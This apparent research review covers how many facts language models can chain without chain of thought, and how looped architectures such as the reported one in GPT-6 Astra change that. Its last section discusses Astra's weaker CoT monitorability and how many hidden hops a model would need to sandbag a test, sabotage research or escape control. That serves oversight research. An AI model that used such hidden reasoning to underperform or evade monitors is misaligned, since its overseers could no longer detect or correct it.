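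*Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, the market for the easier question, excludes few-shot prompts that contain similar problems. It also requires the correct answer at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Opus 4.5 needed no solved examples and was right 128 times out of 128 at temperature 1, which allows random variation. It would almost certainly be right at temperature 0 too, so its result meets both rules. Gemini's result breaks the first rule because Greenblatt always gave it twenty solved examples to keep it from reasoning.

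Under the same rules, the result on the harder question is less clear. Greenblatt found that writing a longer opening for Gemini's reply stopped it from reasoning on this question when the prompt had no solved examples. But with his usual prompt, Gemini always reasoned at temperature 0, so he could not get a valid answer. At temperature 0.3, all eight of the responses that contained no reasoning were correct.

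Gao also wanted models to do well on similar questions, so that one lucky answer wouldn't be enough. In the market's comments, he wrote that they should get close to 99% on similarly simple sums. He would accept 96%, but 70% would mean that something was wrong. With no solved examples, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% on the similar sums, or 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. The model passes the test as worded but falls short of Gao's standard. Greenblatt replied that some of the similar questions are bound to be harder than the original, and argues that both markets should resolve to yes.

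Traders on Manifold Markets put the chance of a yes on the easier question at 49% before Greenblatt posted his results. Afterward they put it at 90%, but the market was not marked as resolved.

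## Why the number of hops is limited, and what looped models change

Claude Opus 4.5 could usually follow four links when the prompt supplied them, but no model Greenblatt tested could recall four facts in a row. One explanation is that a model stores its facts in particular layers and passes through each layer only once. If the model doesn't work out which fact it needs next until layer 30, and that fact is stored in layer 10, it can no longer retrieve it.

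### Facts in layers already passed

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They used Wikidata to write 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and ran them on six open models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove shortcuts, they dropped any question a model could still answer after they deleted the song or the word "performer". They compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

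The researchers tested what a hidden state contained by copying it into a second prompt, in place of a word that the model had to describe. If the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" makes the model write about John Lennon, the bridge entity, then the model has identified him by that layer. They recovered the bridge entity this way in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average when the model answered correctly, and the answer appeared around layer 17.

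The bridge entity tended to appear in later layers when a model failed. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it appeared at layer 12 on average in failures, compared with layer 9 in successes. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

The researchers then tried a method they call back-patching. They saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same question again and pasted the saved state into an earlier layer, so that the layers in between processed it twice. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position in the text, at least one of these patches produced the right answer.

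"At least one" is a generous standard because a 40-layer model has 780 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, so some of these successes may be luck. But at the end of the question, the transplants that worked in LLaMA 2 13B mostly went from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts, and luck alone would not produce that pattern.

*Back Attention* (2025) describes a more permanent fix, which lets a model's lower layers read hidden states from its higher layers. This improved accuracy in five language models on five reasoning datasets, and let a one-layer transformer match a two-layer one.

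If each hop has to begin above the layer where the previous one finished, a long chain will run out of layers that hold the facts it needs. That would fit Gemini 3 Pro's sudden failure at four hops. But layer order can't be the only obstacle, because Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store invented first-hop facts in lower layers than the second-hop facts, and it still could not chain them.

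### Answers that appear before the bridge

A later paper, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), questions whether models work through the hops in order. It used the same method of reading hidden states on questions with up to four hops. The analysis covered questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and where both the first bridge entity and the final answer could be read from its hidden states. The answer became readable in an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

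If a model needed the bridge to find the answer, it should not have the answer before it has the bridge. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the relevant one. On this view, back-patching works more by strengthening the early recall than by providing extra layers.

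To test whether the early recall affects a model's output, the researchers disrupted the hidden states in early layers at the end of the question. This hurt GPT-J, the older and weaker model, more than disrupting those at the question's subject did. In Llama 3 8B, it had much less effect than disrupting the subject. So the stronger model often had the answer early but seems to have relied on it less. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still appeared before the answer on average, at every number of hops.

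A memorised shortcut would also make the answer appear around layer 4 of 32, before any of the intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues checked that the models knew the single facts but, unlike Biran and colleagues, did not filter out shortcuts. Their result is therefore weak evidence about questions like Greenblatt's, where the facts are too unrelated for loose association to produce the answer. They also tested only two small models, and a larger one may behave differently.

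### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer can reuse layers its hidden states have already passed through, because it runs them through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs the whole stack twice, so its hidden states go through 44 rounds of processing. The 23rd round applies layer 1 again, this time to the output of the first 22 rounds.

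For a two-hop question, a looped model can identify John Lennon on the first pass and look up his wife on the second, even if it stores that fact in an early layer. Looping resembles back-patching, except that the model trains with the loop in place and nobody has to choose which layers to connect.

Looping gives a model more computation without adding knowledge. Raschka describes experiments from 2025 in which looping left the amount a model could memorise almost unchanged but improved its results on multi-step maths problems. Looping is therefore a promising remedy for multi-hop failures, in which the model has already memorised every fact it needs.

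A looped model mainly saves memory, because it stores fewer layers. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

Looping drew wide attention in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, used it. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), only part of the model is looped. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Raschka, writing the following week, thought the report was probably right but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

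OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations that must happen one after another to produce a token. Astra can therefore be at most about twice as deep as GPT-4, whether or not it loops. Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

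Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but did not think it settled the matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes his worry that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could easily increase it. To get more depth from an ordinary model, developers would have to train a deeper one. Some small looped models can already run with different numbers of loops. Researchers trained one called Huginn on varying numbers of loops, and it could make use of up to 64.

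Two later models use far fewer loops. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, uses four, and Loopie, with 20 billion, uses two. The post's author had not read most of the research on looping and asked the AI model Claude Fable to summarise it. According to that summary, a small number of loops currently seems to make the best use of computing power, though Fable found no direct test of more loops in models as large as the leading ones.

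Even doubling the depth could matter a good deal. The same post cites an estimate that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without CoT, measured by the time a person would need. At that rate, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. But the estimate comes from open models that differed in more than depth, and according to the post, loops will probably help less than new layers.

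### Shortening a question one hop at a time

Soon after Astra's release, Rohan Subramani compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran each of his 24 hand-written prompts at least 20 times on each model, totaling 540 samples per model. In the prompts, he told the models to give the final answer as their first token. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

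Subramani's most informative question asks for a chemical element and starts from the city where Albert Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through that city, then the national capital farthest down the river, then the inventor that capital's international airport is named after. The number of letters in the inventor's surname is the element's atomic number. Subramani then shortened the question by giving the model one intermediate answer at a time.

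| Where the question starts | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The step counts in the table include the letter count, although it isn't a recalled fact. Subramani estimates four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol, assuming at least one fact is somewhat rare.

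Astra scored 70% when the question started from the Danube and 62% when it started from Ulm, a gap that could easily be chance with 50 samples each. Its score fell to 20% when it also had to recall Einstein's birthplace, although that is probably the best-known fact in the chain. This looks more like a limit on the number of steps than a problem with obscure facts, but a single question is weak evidence for that.

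The question is also easier to guess than Greenblatt's. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves about seven likely elements, so a guess could be right more often than the 5% he allowed. Few international airports are named after inventors, which might let a model skip the river and the capital. Neither shortcut explains the overall pattern. Sol could have used both, but it still scored close to zero on the longer versions, and a model that skipped the early links should not get worse when the question adds more of them.

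Subramani calls his study unsystematic. It has no error bars, and he warns that the hop counts on his charts may be off by one. Repeating a question 50 times gives a good estimate of how a model handles that question but little information about how it handles others. He also picked the examples he discusses because he found them instructive. The results are good evidence that Astra can chain more facts than Sol, but much weaker evidence for the exact number.

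### Ten hops when the facts are in the prompt

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports similar evidence from a larger set of tests, 37 benchmarks run with CoT turned off. One benchmark has 1,000 lookup questions in which the model follows a chain through information in the prompt. Astra answered all of them correctly, including those with ten hops. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 63%.

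Astra also benefits from filler tokens. It scored 77% on competition maths problems without filler, and about 12 points higher when the prompt included a count to 500 after the question. That gain was roughly twice Opus 4.5's in Greenblatt's maths tests. However, filler lowered Astra's score on one set of numerical questions.

The post's main aim was to estimate Astra's time horizon without CoT, meaning how long the tasks it completes half the time would take a human. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on an assumption. Astra did so well that the tests no longer showed where it starts to fail, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. Without these, the same calculation gives two and a half hours.

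Some short puzzles remain hard for Astra. It solved 31% of the sudoku questions and 15% of those on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic. Its perfect score on ten-hop lookups therefore doesn't mean that it can do every ten-step task without writing out the steps. In a lookup, each step is a simple match and the question gives the order of the steps.

### Looping, general ability or leaked questions

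Astra did well on questions Subramani had just made up, so contamination, meaning training on the test questions, cannot explain those results. Contamination could still have inflated Astra's scores on older published problems. Subramani had suspected it before running his test because he could not see how a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 could solve maths problems that take people half an hour.

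He now leans towards looping. A looped model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times, and it carries a whole hidden state from one pass to the next, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to reduce each step to a token. This fits the account of Biran and colleagues well, but it explains less about the ten-hop lookups, where the facts were in the prompt and Astra had nothing to retrieve from memory. Looping might help there by letting the same layers match one entry and then the next.

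OpenAI and Raschka attribute less to the architecture. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is confident that Astra's greater control over what it writes in its CoT is "not differentially due to any architectural changes." OpenAI reports that this control rose together with the ability to answer without CoT, but its statement about architecture does not directly explain why that ability improved. Raschka credits Astra's overall performance mainly to better training methods and data, with perhaps a little help from looping.

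Subramani objects that calling a model more capable doesn't explain how it fits more recalls into one forward pass. He is right that there must be some mechanism, but better training could produce one. A model might learn to recognise the bridge entity in an earlier layer, or to store useful facts in more than one place. Two-hop scores had already risen steeply between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so Astra's improvement continues a trend.

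Looping plausibly caused part of the gain, but comparing Astra with Sol or GPT-5.5 can't show how much, because the models also differ in their training. The cleanest test would be to run Astra with different numbers of loops, or to train two versions that differ only in looping, but only OpenAI could do either.

### What hop counts mean for oversight

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because Astra writes shorter and less informative CoTs. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". He told journalists that the company might supplement it by monitoring activations or find ways to make its models write more, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also said that Astra still seems to struggle to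 conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

It is hard to say how many hops would be dangerous. Subramani guesses that a model would need zero to three hops of hidden reasoning to deliberately underperform on a test, and many to escape its developers' control. He says he has no precise numbers for the harder cases. Geoffrey Irving, who is quoted in the post on Astra's architecture, has asked specialists in the theory of computation whether limiting a model's depth makes it safe. So far they agree that the limit would have to be very low to help much.

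One reader of *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* questioned whether the hops in such tests correspond to any real threat. The reader argued that a model trying to sabotage AI research would probably have seen the relevant facts together during training, so it would not need to connect unrelated ones.

Greenblatt largely accepted the point. He said he had studied the problem because models were surprisingly bad at it, and because it might reveal a more general weakness in what they can do in a single forward pass. He does not know how many hops would correspond to effective scheming. He expects a misaligned model's best opportunities to come when the relevant information is not in its prompt, but he expects the facts it needs to be much more closely associated than those in his questions.

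If he is right, a model's score on unrelated trivia probably understates how well it could reason silently about sabotage. If the facts are in the prompt instead, as Balesni and colleagues expected, the lookup test is the better guide, and Astra made no mistakes on it at ten hops.
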